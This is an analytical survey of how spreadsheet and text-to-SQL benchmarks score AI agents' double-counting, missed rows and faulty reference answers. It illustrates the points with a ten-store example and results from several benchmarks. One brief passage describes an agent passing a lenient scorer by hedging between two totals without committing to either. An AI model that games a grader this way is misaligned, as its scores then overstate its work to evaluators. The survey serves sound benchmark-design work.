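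*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model as a grader on tasks from SpreadsheetBench. For each task, a judge based on Claude Opus 4.8 separately scored two finished workbooks, one right and one wrong. The judge could run code and take screenshots of the workbook, but it had no reference answer. It earned one point for scoring the right workbook higher and half a point for a tie. It averaged 71.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Revising its instructions over several rounds raised the average only to 72.8%, a change well within the variation between runs.

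Many of the lost points may have come from ties, since a judge that tied on 56% of pairs and got the rest right would score 72%. But a tie still means the judge couldn't tell a correct workbook from an incorrect one.

A judge that recomputes an answer can repeat the agent's mistake. If the agent adds up the whole sales column, including the subtotal rows, and reports 2,020, a judge that runs the same code will get 2,020 and may accept it. A rubric that gives the total as 1,000 could lead the judge to check for subtotal rows.

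## How do agents double-count, and which scoring rules catch it?

An agent double-counts when it includes the same quantity more than once in a total or count. On the ten-store sheet, it could add the subtotal rows to the store rows, which doubles the answer, so any numeric rule rejects it. It could also count both copies of store J, which adds only 2%, and some rules accept the result.

### Totals listed beside their parts

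An agent that adds up every cell in a column with a full set of subtotals gets twice the true total, or three times if the column also has a grand total at the bottom.

Tables of official statistics often have the same problem in a category column. A population table might list 480 men, 520 women and a "total" of 1,000 for one town, and adding the three rows gives 2,000. If the table also splits people by age group and has an "all ages" row for each sex, each person is counted four times. Shares are also wrong, since dividing the 520 women by 2,000 gives 26% instead of 52%.

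When a spreadsheet lists both the parts and their total, the agent has to use one or the other, and questions rarely say which. Someone who asks for a town's population assumes that whoever answers will notice that the sheet includes both.

A careless text search can also count people twice. The word "female" contains "male", so a search for "male" finds both. If the agent then adds the women, it reports 1,520 people. Ma, Shankar and colleagues found a version of this mistake in an agent's work on cancer records. The agent's search pattern for MALE also matched FEMALE, so it mislabelled patients.

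### Records that appear more than once

One line of code can remove exact copies like the second J, if the agent looks for them. But if the copy said "Store J", or had a space after the name, that line would keep both rows, and the agent would count eleven stores instead of ten. Removing duplicates can also delete real data, because two identical rows may record two separate sales.

Agents may not look for variants of a name or identifier unless someone warns them. In the database benchmark by Ma, Shankar and colleagues, some identifiers contain errors like those in scanned text, such as the letter O in place of a zero. The team tested agents with and without hints about these errors. Without hints, the agents never discovered the errors in the federal spending data and answered wrongly. On that data, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 48.9 tool calls per attempt with hints and 22.7 without. These errors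 stopped records in different tables from matching and did not inflate a total, but finding duplicates under variant names takes the same kind of checking.

Two copies of a record may also disagree. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a second row for one hood model to a 40-record ledger of kitchen range hoods, with the same barcodes but a quantity of 25 instead of 43. Claude Sonnet 5 added up all 41 rows and reported 1,176. The true total is 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which row is right, so the agent should have pointed out the conflict and asked. The eight models in the study almost never did this, averaging 0.46% on questions with conflicting values or column headings, where 100% means flagging the problem every time instead of answering.

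Joining two tables on a shared column, such as the store name, can create duplicate rows that are not in the file. If a second table lists store managers, and store A has two, the joined table has two rows for A, each with A's sales of 180. Summing the sales then gives 1,180 instead of 1,000. The agent can avoid this by adding up the sales before it joins the tables. Shi and colleagues split some of their tables into linked files, but their rules forbid duplicate keys and require that a join recover the original table row by row. These rules keep the reference answers sound, but they also prevent those tasks from testing whether agents notice a join that repeats rows.

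The same quantity may also appear on two sheets, or on two lines with different names. If a workbook has an "All stores" sheet and a "Top stores" sheet that repeats A, B and C, an agent that adds both sheets gets 1,480. The takeover model from *SpreadsheetBench 2*, which Claude Opus 4.6 only partly repaired, counted the current portion of long-term debt twice in total liabilities and net income twice in net cash flow. Claude left in place an error that counted one lease balance under both short-term and long-term liabilities. The two lines have different labels, so the repetition shows only in their formulas. Claude had grouped this error with some averaging formulas that might have been deliberate, and decided to fix only the clear cases.

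### How often agents do it

None of these benchmarks reports how often agents double-count when they answer questions, so the evidence is indirect.

Hasegawa and colleagues categorized their agent's wrong answers on DataGovBench when it ran Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest group, at 32.4%, was filter errors, in which the agent missed a condition that the question left unstated. Their example is a table with rows for male, female and total, where summing every row double-counts. They call double-counting a common case but don't count it separately, so its share of all the wrong answers could be anywhere up to about a third. The agent works from a summary that lists the categories in each column, so the model had probably seen the word "total" and still failed to filter it out. DataGovBench requires text answers to match exactly, so even double-counts that change the answer only slightly fail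 and turn up in the error analysis. Under a wide tolerance, some of them would pass and be left out of that analysis.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* measures double-counting separately, but only in its debugging tasks, where agents repair workbooks. The table compares the share of target cells each model restored in double-counting cases with its share across all ten error types.

| Model | Double-counting cases | All debugging tasks |
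|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.3% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 32.6% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.8% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5 | 16.3% | 29.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 15.7% | 16.8% |

Double-counting doesn't seem unusually hard to fix, since four models did better on it than on debugging overall and four did worse. With 100 tasks covering ten types, each figure in the middle column is probably based on few workbooks. The scores also depend on how many other cells use the faulty one. In the takeover model, Claude left one double-count unfixed, and because other cells depended on it, about 10% of the target cells were wrong. The same mistake in a cell that no other cell uses would have barely lowered the score.

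A repair score can't be converted into a rate of wrong answers. A debugging agent knows that the workbook has errors and looks for them, while an agent answering a question isn't warned. But the debugging workbooks average 21 sheets, and the agent has to trace formulas across them.

In the newest study, published in August 2026, Shi and colleagues changed copies of the spreadsheets in AIDABench and in an older set of questions about CSV files. In 64 of the copies, they added rows that are not real records, such as summary rows, samples and checks. They added at most 10% of the original number of rows, and a label in the table identified what each added row was. They scored each model only on copies of questions it had answered correctly before the change.

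For all eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, adding these rows was the most damaging of the 12 kinds of change that should have left the answer the same. Splitting or merging sheets was the second most damaging for seven of them. Shuffling rows or columns did little harm. Not all of the failures with added rows are double-counting, because a sample row inflates a total without repeating anything in it. Some failures will also be chance, since a model may miss a question it solved before even if nothing has changed. But chance affects the shuffled copies too, so it can't explain why the added rows did so much more damage.

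### When a wrong total passes

Suppose the true total is T, the agent counts an amount D one extra time, and it misses an amount M. Its answer is T + D − M, so its relative error is

|(T + D − M) − T| / T = |D − M| / T

The answer passes if this is no larger than the relative tolerance. The score therefore depends only on the difference between the two mistakes, however large each one is. The table applies this to the ten-store sheet, where T is 1,000.

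| Agent's mistake | D | M | Answer | Error | 5% tolerance | 2.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the whole column | 1,020 | 0 | 2,020 | 102% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Counts J twice | 20 | 0 | 1,020 | 2% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Misses I | 0 | 40 | 960 | 4% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Misses I and counts J twice | 20 | 40 | 980 | 2% | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The last agent made two mistakes but came closer to the correct answer than the agent that only missed I. With a 2.5% tolerance, the last agent passes and the other fails.

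If store J had sold 40 instead of 20, an agent that missed store I and counted J twice would still get the true total of 1,020, and even exact match would accept its answer. Mistakes rarely cancel exactly in real workbooks, but these two partly cancel whenever both involve positive amounts, and a tolerance then accepts some of the wrong totals.

Small double-counts are more likely to fall within a percentage tolerance when the table is large. If a table has n rows with similar values, counting one of them twice in a total gives an error of 1/n, so a 5% tolerance accepts the answer if the table has at least 20 rows. The FinSheet-Bench files have 34 to 152 companies, so counting one average-sized company twice would add 2.9% to a total in the smallest file and 0.7% in the largest. DataGovBench tables average 210,000 rows, and in a table of that size an agent could count 10,000 typical rows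 twice and stay within 5%.

The range hood total of 1,176 is 2.2% above one possible answer and 3.8% above the other, so a 5% tolerance would accept it whichever answer is used as the reference.

A scoring rule that allows a small percentage error can accept a total-cost answer that counts a cost twice but reject a profit answer with the same mistake. When profit is smaller than total costs, the same error is a larger percentage of it.

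An agent can also pass by hedging if the scorer accepts any matching number in a reply, as the scripts of Ma, Shankar and colleagues do. "Total sales were 1,020, or 1,000 if the second J is a duplicate" would pass even with zero tolerance. That reply is more useful than 1,020 alone because it mentions the possible duplicate, but the agent hasn't decided which total is right.

### Asking for the row count

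Exact scoring catches every mistake in the table above, but not the case where J sold 40. A benchmark can also require the agent to report how many rows the total includes. An agent that counts J twice would report 11 instead of 10. A count is a whole number with no units, so a program can compare it exactly.

Checking the row count doesn't catch every error either. An agent that omits store I and counts store J twice still uses ten rows, the correct number. Asking how many different stores the total covers would catch this error, because the answer would be nine instead of ten.

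| Agent's mistake | Exact total | Number of rows | Number of different stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts J twice | Caught (1,020) | Caught (11) | Not caught (10) |
| Misses I and counts J twice | Caught (980) | Not caught (10) | Caught (9) |
| The same, if J had sold 40 | Not caught (1,020) | Not caught (10) | Caught (9) |

Asking for the average is a less dependable check. Counting J twice gives 1,020 / 11, or about 92.7 per store instead of 100. That is 7.3% too low, so it fails a 5% tolerance that the total would pass. But the average fails only because J is a small store. Duplicating a store that sold exactly 100 would leave the average unchanged.

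These extra questions change the test. An agent that must report how many different stores it included may notice the duplicate while counting, and then do better than it would for a user who asks only for the total.

### Changed copies of the file

Another check is to test on several versions of the file, as the original SpreadsheetBench does. Ma and colleagues did this because a solution could give the right result on one spreadsheet and fail on another with the same layout. Their annotators changed the data in most files twice, concentrating on cases that cause trouble in practice, such as cells that should contain zero but are empty. The model writes one piece of code that has to work on all three versions. On a sample of 50 tasks, human experts got 71% of the versions right, but they got every version right on only 62% of the tasks.

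This method suits editing tasks because the benchmark can rerun the agent's code on each copy. An agent that answers a question returns only a number, so the benchmark has to rerun the agent itself, and three copies require three agent runs. The agent may also take a different approach each time.

The new values have to differ enough for the scoring rule to catch errors that cancelled out in the original sheet. In the version of the ten-store sheet where I and J each sold 40, an agent that misses I and counts J twice still gets the right total. If a copy changes J's sales to 25, the true total becomes 1,005 and the same agent gets 990. Exact match catches the error, but the answer is only 1.5% off and passes a rule that allows 5% error. If the copy changes J's sales to 100 instead, the true total is 1,080 and the agent gets 1,140, which is 5.6% off and fails both rules.

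Multiplying every amount by the same factor doesn't help, because D, M and T scale together and |D − M| / T stays the same. FinSheet-Bench disguises its purchase figures in nearly this way, using one factor for the whole file and a separate adjustment of up to 5% for each value. Two amounts of 40 that cancelled before would differ by at most 4 after the adjustments, or about 0.4% of the total, so a new set of factors would rarely reveal the mistake under that benchmark's tolerance.

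Shi and colleagues instead made copies that add a trap but keep the right answer the same. If an agent solves the original but gives a higher total for the copy with a summary row, the added row is the likely cause. These copies are better for finding out why an agent fails, while changing the values is better for catching an answer that was right by luck.

### Naming the wrong answer

Benchmark makers can often predict the number that a double-counting agent will give. Shi and colleagues recorded the result an agent would get by including each row they added, and rejected the copy if that result matched the correct answer. Makers of any benchmark could keep such a list and run their scorer on the predicted wrong answers before publishing. If the scorer accepted 1,020 for the ten-store total, the tolerance would be too wide. After a test, they could also use the list to count how many failures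 were double-counts, which DataGovBench's error analysis doesn't report.

A rubric can include a criterion for a predicted mistake. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, has a criterion that requires subtotals to sum their items correctly and agree with the totals above them. A workbook fails if a sum leaves out an item or includes one twice, even if the result looks plausible. The judge has to check which cells each formula covers, and so could catch two mistakes that cancel out.

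A judge that reads only the agent's reply can't check that, but a criterion can still name the wrong figure. If the rubric already requires a total of 1,000, also forbidding 1,020 doesn't change an all-or-nothing score when the judge applies both criteria correctly. But it records why the agent failed and gives the judge another chance to reject a wrong total. If the criterion were "Does not mention 1,020", an agent would fail for explaining that the rows add up to 1,020 because J appears twice, even if it then gave 1,000. The wording "Does not give 1,020 as the total" avoids this problem.

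## How do agents miss rows, and which scoring rules catch it?

An agent that overlooks store I on the ten-store sheet reports total sales of 960 instead of 1,000, and it names H and J as the small stores instead of H, I and J. Each figure it used is correct, but its row coverage, the share of the relevant rows that it took into account, is incomplete. This kind of mistake is hard to spot from the answer alone, because a reader who looks up H and J will find that both are small stores.

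### Output that stops early

An agent working in Python often starts by printing the top of the sheet, and the usual command shows five rows. On the ten-store sheet, those are stores A to E. An agent that adds up only those rows gets 710. One that writes code to add up the whole column gets 2,020, because it hasn't seen the subtotals or the second row for store J and so counts some values twice.

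Computing on the whole table in Python avoids copying thousands of rows into the model's input. Wang and colleagues built an agent that works this way, and its accuracy on SheetBench fell from 79.1% to 65.1% when they replaced the Python environment with tool calls that pass data back to the model.

The harness may also cut long output before the model sees it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured this with an agent that diagnoses computer faults from logs of operating-system activity. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, keeping only the beginning of each. In the cut results, a list near the start of the output reached the model 99.3% of the time, and a list further down only 4.7% of the time. The model had plenty of room for the missing text, since its largest input used 5.75% of the limit. On a printed spreadsheet,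 a cut like this would remove the bottom rows.

Agents can sometimes find the answer even when their tool results are cut. In a controlled test with 15 runs per setting, the agent named the faulty process in all 15 runs with cutting and in 14 without it, though it needed 28% more tool calls when its results were cut. But the faulty process was the busiest one, so it came near the top of every sorted table the agent made. Store I is a small row that appears in one place, so an agent that loses it can't find it elsewhere. When Sehgal and colleagues tried a larger log in which the culprit didn't stand out, the agent succeeded in three of six runs without cutting and in none of five with it. These samples are too small to prove much, but the difference is in the expected direction.

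Agent frameworks differ in how they shorten long tool results. Of the seven that Sehgal and colleagues examined, one keeps only the first 500 characters (a few dozen short rows), another deletes the middle of any result over 20,000 characters, and three don't shorten results. The database benchmark by Ma, Shankar and colleagues saves any result over 10,000 characters to a file, so the agent can read the rest.

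It also matters whether the agent knows that something is missing. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that after the harness cut the output, 76.9% of agents' next actions narrowed the query if the harness gave guidance, compared with 44.0% if it didn't. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) argues that a stronger model doesn't solve this. Many tools return the first page of results without indicating what they left out, and no model can recover a fact that the tool never gives it.

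### Filters and joins that drop rows

An agent can see the whole sheet and still write code that skips part of it. *Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that had to add up employees' leave entries but looked for the employee's name in column L instead of column A. Column L was mostly empty in those rows, so the filter discarded almost everything and the totals came out close to zero.

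A total near zero is obviously wrong, and any numeric rule rejects it. A filter that drops a quarter of the rows is more dangerous because the result looks reasonable. In one task from *DAComp*, a benchmark of data engineering and analysis (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to select records by education requirement. Some records stated the requirement in its own column, and others only in the text of the job description. The agent filtered the column and never searched the text, so it analysed 9,073 of the 11,838 relevant records, or 77%. The rubric gave it one of four points for this part of the task. If the 2,765 missing records differ from the rest, every average and percentage the agent calculated afterwards is off too.

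Agents can also miss rows when their text searches don't cover every way a value is written. In the patent questions in the benchmark by Ma, Shankar and colleagues, dates appear in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". None of the agents' search patterns covered every form, and no agent answered any of the three patent questions correctly.

Amounts can disappear in the same way. In the benchmark's federal spending data, one contract's value might read "1.5M", another "one million five hundred thousand dollars", and another "$1,050,000 + $450,000". A common way of converting text to numbers in Python replaces whatever it can't read with a blank. A sum then skips the blanks, and the agent gets an incomplete total with no error message.

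An agent can lose rows when it joins two tables that spell the same identifier differently. About 73% of the benchmark's questions involve identifiers that differ between databases, such as "bid_123" in one and "bref_123" in another. An ordinary join keeps only the rows that match in both tables. If a second table listed store H as "Store H", joining on the store name would drop H and reduce the ten-store total to 940.

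Agents are less likely than people to miss hidden rows, because the usual Python libraries read them like any others. An agent is more likely to miss them if it works from a picture of the sheet, or if it assumes that rows hidden by a filter don't count.

Agents often don't notice that a sum is incomplete. *DataClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial data analysis, sorts failed runs by the first operation that went wrong.

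| First operation to fail | Run ended in a wrong answer | Agent gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact about one entity | 37.2% | 45.7% |
| Counting or adding up | 69.0% | 10.6% |

A likely reason for the difference is that a failed lookup often returns nothing, so the agent can notice the error, while a sum over too few rows still returns a number.

### Accuracy by file and question type in FinSheet-Bench

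FinSheet-Bench shows how accuracy changes with the size of a sheet and with the number of rows a question draws on. The models received each sheet as text and had no tools, so they had to keep track of the rows themselves. Ravnik and colleagues report the average accuracy of their ten model configurations on each of the 24 files. These five show the range:

| Companies in the file | Funds | Average accuracy |
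|---|---|---|
| About 59 | 5 | 86.2% (highest) |
| 114 | 6 | 70.7% |
| 34 | 3 | 56.8% |
| About 72 | 9 | 49.5% |
| 152 | 8 | 48.6% (lowest) |

The largest file was the hardest, even though its average leaves out GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest model, which couldn't take in a file that long. But length accounted for only about 30% of the variation in accuracy between files for the three best models, and the file with 34 companies was harder than the one with 114. Longer files also tended to have more funds and more complicated layouts. On the largest file, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82% of the questions right, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with reasoning switched on, each got 55%.

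The type of question made a larger difference than the file:

| Question type | Example | All ten configurations | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | Is this company sold or still held? | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| List | Which companies are in the newest fund? | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Filter | Which funds have unsold investments? | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| Total, average or maximum | What is the average purchase value per fund? | 53.7% | 76.2% |
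| Count | How many companies are in each fund? | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Sort | List all companies by earnings at purchase | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Median of a ratio | Median net debt to earnings for all funds | 19.6% | 33.3% |

Models rarely had trouble finding a single row, but their accuracy fell when the answer depended on many rows. Four of the five best models made no mistakes when asked for one company's value at purchase.

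Counting questions come closest to measuring row coverage, since the answer is the number of rows in each fund. But a wrong count doesn't prove that a model missed a row, because it may have put the row in the wrong fund. Ravnik and colleagues think the main difficulty was finding where one fund ends and the next begins. Wrong totals and medians may also come from arithmetic errors, since a model without tools has to do the calculations itself. The team plans to test reading and calculation errors separately. Until someone does, nobody can say how much of the drop comes from missed rows.

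Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's score from 57.7% to 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 66.7% to 80.2%. GPT-5.2 wrote about 11 times as much text with reasoning on, which gave it room to go through the rows one by one. Vendors may change other settings along with the reasoning mode, so the extra text may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### Four failed attempts on GDP.xlsx

Agents with tools also miss evidence. Garre and colleagues describe four failed attempts on GDP.xlsx in which the file contained the evidence the agent needed.

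In the rent forecast, the agent had to find tenancies with discounts about to end or with breaks (rights to end a lease early) that could still be used. Muse Spark 1.3 found all six tenancies whose discounts were ending and converted the rental values correctly, but it left out the three that qualified only because of a tenant's break. The BreakClauses sheet lists all three. A filter hides one of them, but the other two were visible, so the filter can't be the whole explanation. The agent seems to have applied only the discount condition.

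In the data dictionary task, the agent had to find the form codes that would capture patients who hadn't left home in over four weeks, or who had arthritis. GPT 6 Astra gave three of the eight codes for housebound patients, each with the right value. The five it missed were in the same dictionary, and three of them contain the letters HOUSB. The word "housebound" isn't in the request, so an agent that searched only for the request's wording could easily have stopped too soon. GPT 6 Astra also didn't mention that one form has no arthritis field.

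In the equipment register task, the agent has to find a power cabinet that is labeled only in a pasted diagram. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered +MDY80UC001, which appears in one of the workbook's lists and has the prefix given in the request. The correct answer was +MDY50UC017. An agent that reads only cell values can't find the correct cabinet, and in this case the list contained a plausible wrong one.

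In the certification tracker, GPT 6 Astra had to say which products were cleared. Two products looked equally ready on the main status sheet. Each had a certification pending, which was acceptable only if a particular party was handling it. The agent recommended both products and said the workbook didn't identify who was responsible. That information was on another sheet, and it showed that only one of the two was cleared.

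| Task | Correct items given | Correct items missing | Wrong items given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent forecast | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Data dictionary (housebound codes) | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Equipment register | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Certification tracker | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Missing evidence can make a list too long as well as too short. In the certification tracker, the list included an extra product because the overlooked sheet would have ruled it out.

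Garre and colleagues chose these four attempts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often each failure happens. Better tools wouldn't have been enough to prevent these failures, since the harness already gave models that can view images a way to find all the missing evidence. The team suggests that agents list every sheet and embedded object before answering, check the answer against each condition in the request, and scan for every entry that fits. They haven't tested whether this advice raises scores.

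Some evidence from other work suggests that closer inspection would help. In an automated analysis of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the most common causes were inspecting the workbook too little and choosing the wrong cells to change. Wang and colleagues' agent ends with a checklist that includes whether the answer is complete. Removing that step lowered accuracy by about three points, or roughly two of the 61 question-answering tasks in SheetBench, so the benefit is small and uncertain.

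### Which answers reveal a missing row

For some questions, missing a few rows barely changes the answer. The table shows what three agents would answer on the ten-store sheet if they handled the subtotals and the duplicate correctly. One misses store I, one misses E and F (the stores on either side of the North subtotal), and one reads only the first five stores.

| Question | Correct answer | Misses I | Misses E and F | Reads only A to E |
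|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1,000 | 960 | 800 | 710 |
| Number of stores | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Average sales | 100 | 106.7 | 100 | 142 |
| Median sales | 100 | 110 | 100 | 140 |
| Highest sales | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Stores that sold 60 or less | H, I, J | H, J | H, I, J | None |

All three agents get the highest sales figure right, including the one that read half the stores. The agent that misses E and F also gets the average, the median and the list right, although its total is 20% too low. An agent that skips rows could therefore get full marks on a benchmark that has only questions about averages and maximums.

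Totals and counts reveal missing rows better, provided the tolerance is tight. The total of 960 passes at 5% and fails at 2.5%, and a large table can lose dozens of rows with small values without changing the total much. A count weights all rows equally. In the DAComp case, if the question had asked for the number of matching records, the answer would have been 23% too low, which any common tolerance would reject.

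Precision alone can't show that a list is missing items. The rent and data dictionary answers both have a precision of 1 because every item in them is correct, so a person or model judge who checked each item against the workbook would find nothing wrong. To notice the missing items, the judge would need the full reference list or would have to search the workbook again. The completeness criteria in GDP.xlsx provide that list, and both answers failed them.

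Rules that combine precision and recall also catch answers that miss a large share of the rows. The rent answer has a Jaccard similarity of 0.67 and the dictionary answer 0.38, so both would fail even FinSheet-Bench's looser threshold of 0.75. A rent answer with seven of the nine tenancies would pass it.

Partial credit can make an omission look smaller than it is. The dictionary answer gave only three of eight codes, but it met four of its seven criteria, so it would earn 57% of the marks.

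### Asking for the rows used

A benchmark could ask the agent to return both its answer and the rows behind it. On the ten-store sheet, the agent would report "960, from stores A to H and J". A program could then compare the reported stores with the correct ten and find that I is missing. The list would also reveal when an agent misses I and counts J twice, which a row count would miss. BLUEFIN's question-answering tasks already do something similar on a small scale by requiring the agent to name the source cell.

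An agent might report rows it didn't use. A scorer can check for this by adding up the reported rows and comparing the sum with the agent's answer. If an agent lists all ten stores but answers 960, which isn't their sum, its list doesn't describe its calculation. Asking for the rows, like asking for a row count, may make the agent more careful, so a benchmark should ask for them on only some of its tasks, or publish scores with and without the request.

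DataGovBench tables average 210,000 rows, too many to list in a reply, but the agent could save the row numbers to a file for a program to read. Ravnik and colleagues propose a method for large financial sheets that would produce such a record, though they haven't tried it yet. A model would extract the sheet one company at a time, and ordinary code would do the calculations on the extracted table. A person or a program could then check that table for missing companies before anyone relies on a total.

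The harness could also track coverage without asking the agent. Sehgal and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside accuracy, how much of each tool's output reached the model. An ordinary log can't show this because it records only what the model received. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* proposes that tools mark whether a result is complete, so that later checks don't mistake part of a table for all of it. These records show what the model could read, which isn't the same as what its answer covers. For example, the model can use code to add up a million rows it never sees, or ignore a row it has seen.

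### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

Scoring the agent's steps would catch an agent that gets the right maximum after reading half the sheet, but it could also fail an agent for taking a good shortcut. On the ten-store sheet, an agent can get the correct total of 1,000 by adding the two subtotals, 710 and 290. A scorer that required all ten store rows would mark that answer wrong. In Sehgal and colleagues' experiment, the agent lost 40% of its results when the harness cut them, but it still found the right answer every time. A rule against incomplete reading would have failed 15 correct runs.

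In DAComp, experts list the valid methods for each part of a task in advance, with separate criteria for each method. The judge picks the method closest to what the agent did and applies only those criteria. The data analysis tasks average about 13 such methods and 22 criteria. An incomplete analysis doesn't count as a separate method, so an agent that examines only some provinces is scored against the method that covers all of them and loses marks. If an agent uses a method that isn't on the list, the judge considers whether it suits the question and whether the agent carried it out properly.

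This seems to work reasonably well. The judge agreed with experts on single criteria almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.83 against 0.91). But it takes a lot of work. At least three people annotate each question, and the team also sampled answers from five models to check whether the listed methods covered what agents do. That effort is probably worthwhile for open-ended analysis, where no single number is the right answer.

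When a question has one correct answer, it is better to pass or fail the agent on its answer and use the rows it read and the steps it took to explain failures. If an agent can miss rows and still answer correctly, changing the question or the file takes less work than grading the agent's method. For example, a benchmark that asks for the highest sales can include a second copy of the sheet with the best-selling store near the bottom. An agent that reads only the first five rows will then get the answer wrong.

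## What happens when the reference answer is wrong or the question has no single answer?

Suppose the person who prepared the ten-store reference hadn't noticed that store J had a second row, and recorded total sales of 1,020. Exact match would fail an agent that correctly answered 1,000 and pass one that made the same mistake. A 5% tolerance would pass both, so the scores would not reveal the error in the reference. If the reference were 2,020, the sum of the whole column, the correct agent would fail even with the 5% tolerance.

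### References that double-count or miss rows

Mistakes like these also occur in text-to-SQL benchmarks, in which a system translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A program runs the system's query and a reference query, then compares the results. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) drew 100 random questions from the development set of BIRD, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks. They corrected the 48 that had faults and ran 16 systems on the original and corrected sets.

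Some reference queries counted the same item several times because they lacked DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes repeats. The original benchmark marked a system called CHESS wrong on five questions for this reason, although it had counted correctly. On two of the five, another system, SFT CodeS-15B, left out DISTINCT as the annotators had and was marked right.

After all the corrections, CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. Some of these score changes come from reworded questions rather than corrected queries. With 100 questions, each one is worth one percentage point.

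Reference queries can miss rows. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer text-to-SQL benchmark, four reference queries treat an end date as midnight at the start of that day, so they leave out almost everything recorded on the last day. An agent that correctly included the whole day could be marked wrong.

### How often references are wrong

Jin and Zhu also audited two larger sets of questions. An AI agent ran test queries on each database and reported suspected faults, and SQL experts checked every report. The experts then looked for the same faults in other questions about the same databases.

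Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, instead used a random sample of 200 BIRD questions. Two doctoral students reviewed the questions independently, and two professors settled their disagreements. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), SQL experts checked a sample of questions without knowing which ones an AI audit had flagged. The paper used their results to estimate a rate for the full set.

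| Audit | Questions | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu | 498 from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of the development set | 52.8% |
| Jin and Zhu | 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow | 62.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 from the BIRD development set | 34% |
| *Certified Against Which Oracle?* | 508 text-to-SQL questions | 17.5% (estimate) |

Even the lowest rate in the table is more than one question in six. The rates differ partly because people disagree about what a fault is. The first two teams both count a question as faulty if it has several reasonable readings and the reference allows only one. Such questions make up 30% of the faulty BIRD questions in Jin and Zhu's audit, but only 8% of those Zhou and colleagues labelled faulty.

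BIRD's team revised the development set in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 faults that Zhou and colleagues had found remained. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37% of the revised set is faulty.

Leading systems nevertheless score above 80% on BIRD. If that estimate holds for the questions behind those scores, a system would get only 63% from answering every sound question correctly. To pass 80%, it would also have to match the reference on nearly half of the faulty questions. Some of those matches are harmless, because a faulty query can return the right result on a particular database. In other cases, the system has probably made the same mistake as the reference.

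### The 11 wrong workbooks in SpreadsheetBench 2

In their work on rubrics for SpreadsheetBench 2, Hasanbeig and colleagues report an audit of 19 tasks that found the reference workbook was wrong on 11. The tasks were not a random sample, so this is not an error rate for the whole benchmark.

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the rubrics for 259 tasks in two ways, against one model's attempt and against attempts from three model families. On 20 tasks, the single attempt exposed no problem, but the three-family test led to a change in the rubric. Reviewers examined 19 of those 20, focusing on the cells where the models' workbooks differed from the reference. Such tasks are much more likely than the rest to have a faulty reference.

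If the reviewers were right, at least 11 of the 259 tasks (4%) have a faulty reference, and the number could be much higher because they didn't check the others in this way. But the reviewers were AI agents, and models can agree on a wrong answer. In the audit, 11 of the 19 rubric changes were judged to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. One kind of harmful change made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made.

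Audits that start from disagreements between systems' answers and the reference also miss faulty references that lead the scorer to accept wrong answers. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, the experts found faults in 7.5% of the questions on which the scorer had rejected no answers. The systems' answers to these faulty questions had matched the faulty references, so the scores did not reveal the problem.

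### From 912 SpreadsheetBench tasks to 400

Shortcut's *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025) is a corrected version of the original SpreadsheetBench. Shortcut, which makes a spreadsheet agent, produced it with the benchmark's authors. The original 912 tasks come from questions on Excel forums, and the scorer compares the agent's cells with a single reference workbook. This only works if each task has one correct result, and many didn't:

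- Some instructions were vague, for example about the date format.
- Some tasks had several valid readings.
- Some used functions such as RAND and TODAY, whose results change.
- Some asked for colours, borders or fonts, which the program couldn't check.

Shortcut first ran its agent several times on each task and prioritized those where the agent was consistent but still failed. Spreadsheet specialists then reviewed every task, followed by Shortcut's data team and the original authors. They removed 216 of the 912 tasks and changed another 382, which together make up 66% of the total. They edited the wording of 375 tasks, the reference files of 93 and the starting files of 45. The authors then dropped 296 more tasks that were too easy for a simple agent, which left 400.

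The best score on the full set at the time was 68.9%. On the 400 verified tasks, Shortcut's agent averaged 86%, and it solved 98.2% of them at least once in four attempts. Shortcut didn't report its agent's score on both sets, so it's unknown how much of the increase comes from the corrections. Removing the easy tasks should have lowered the score, but Shortcut acknowledges that the tasks it removed as unscorable may have been harder than average.

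The 98.2% is weaker evidence than it looks for Shortcut's view that the tasks now have unambiguous answers. An agent that chose at random between two reasonable readings of a task would match the reference at least once in four attempts 94% of the time.

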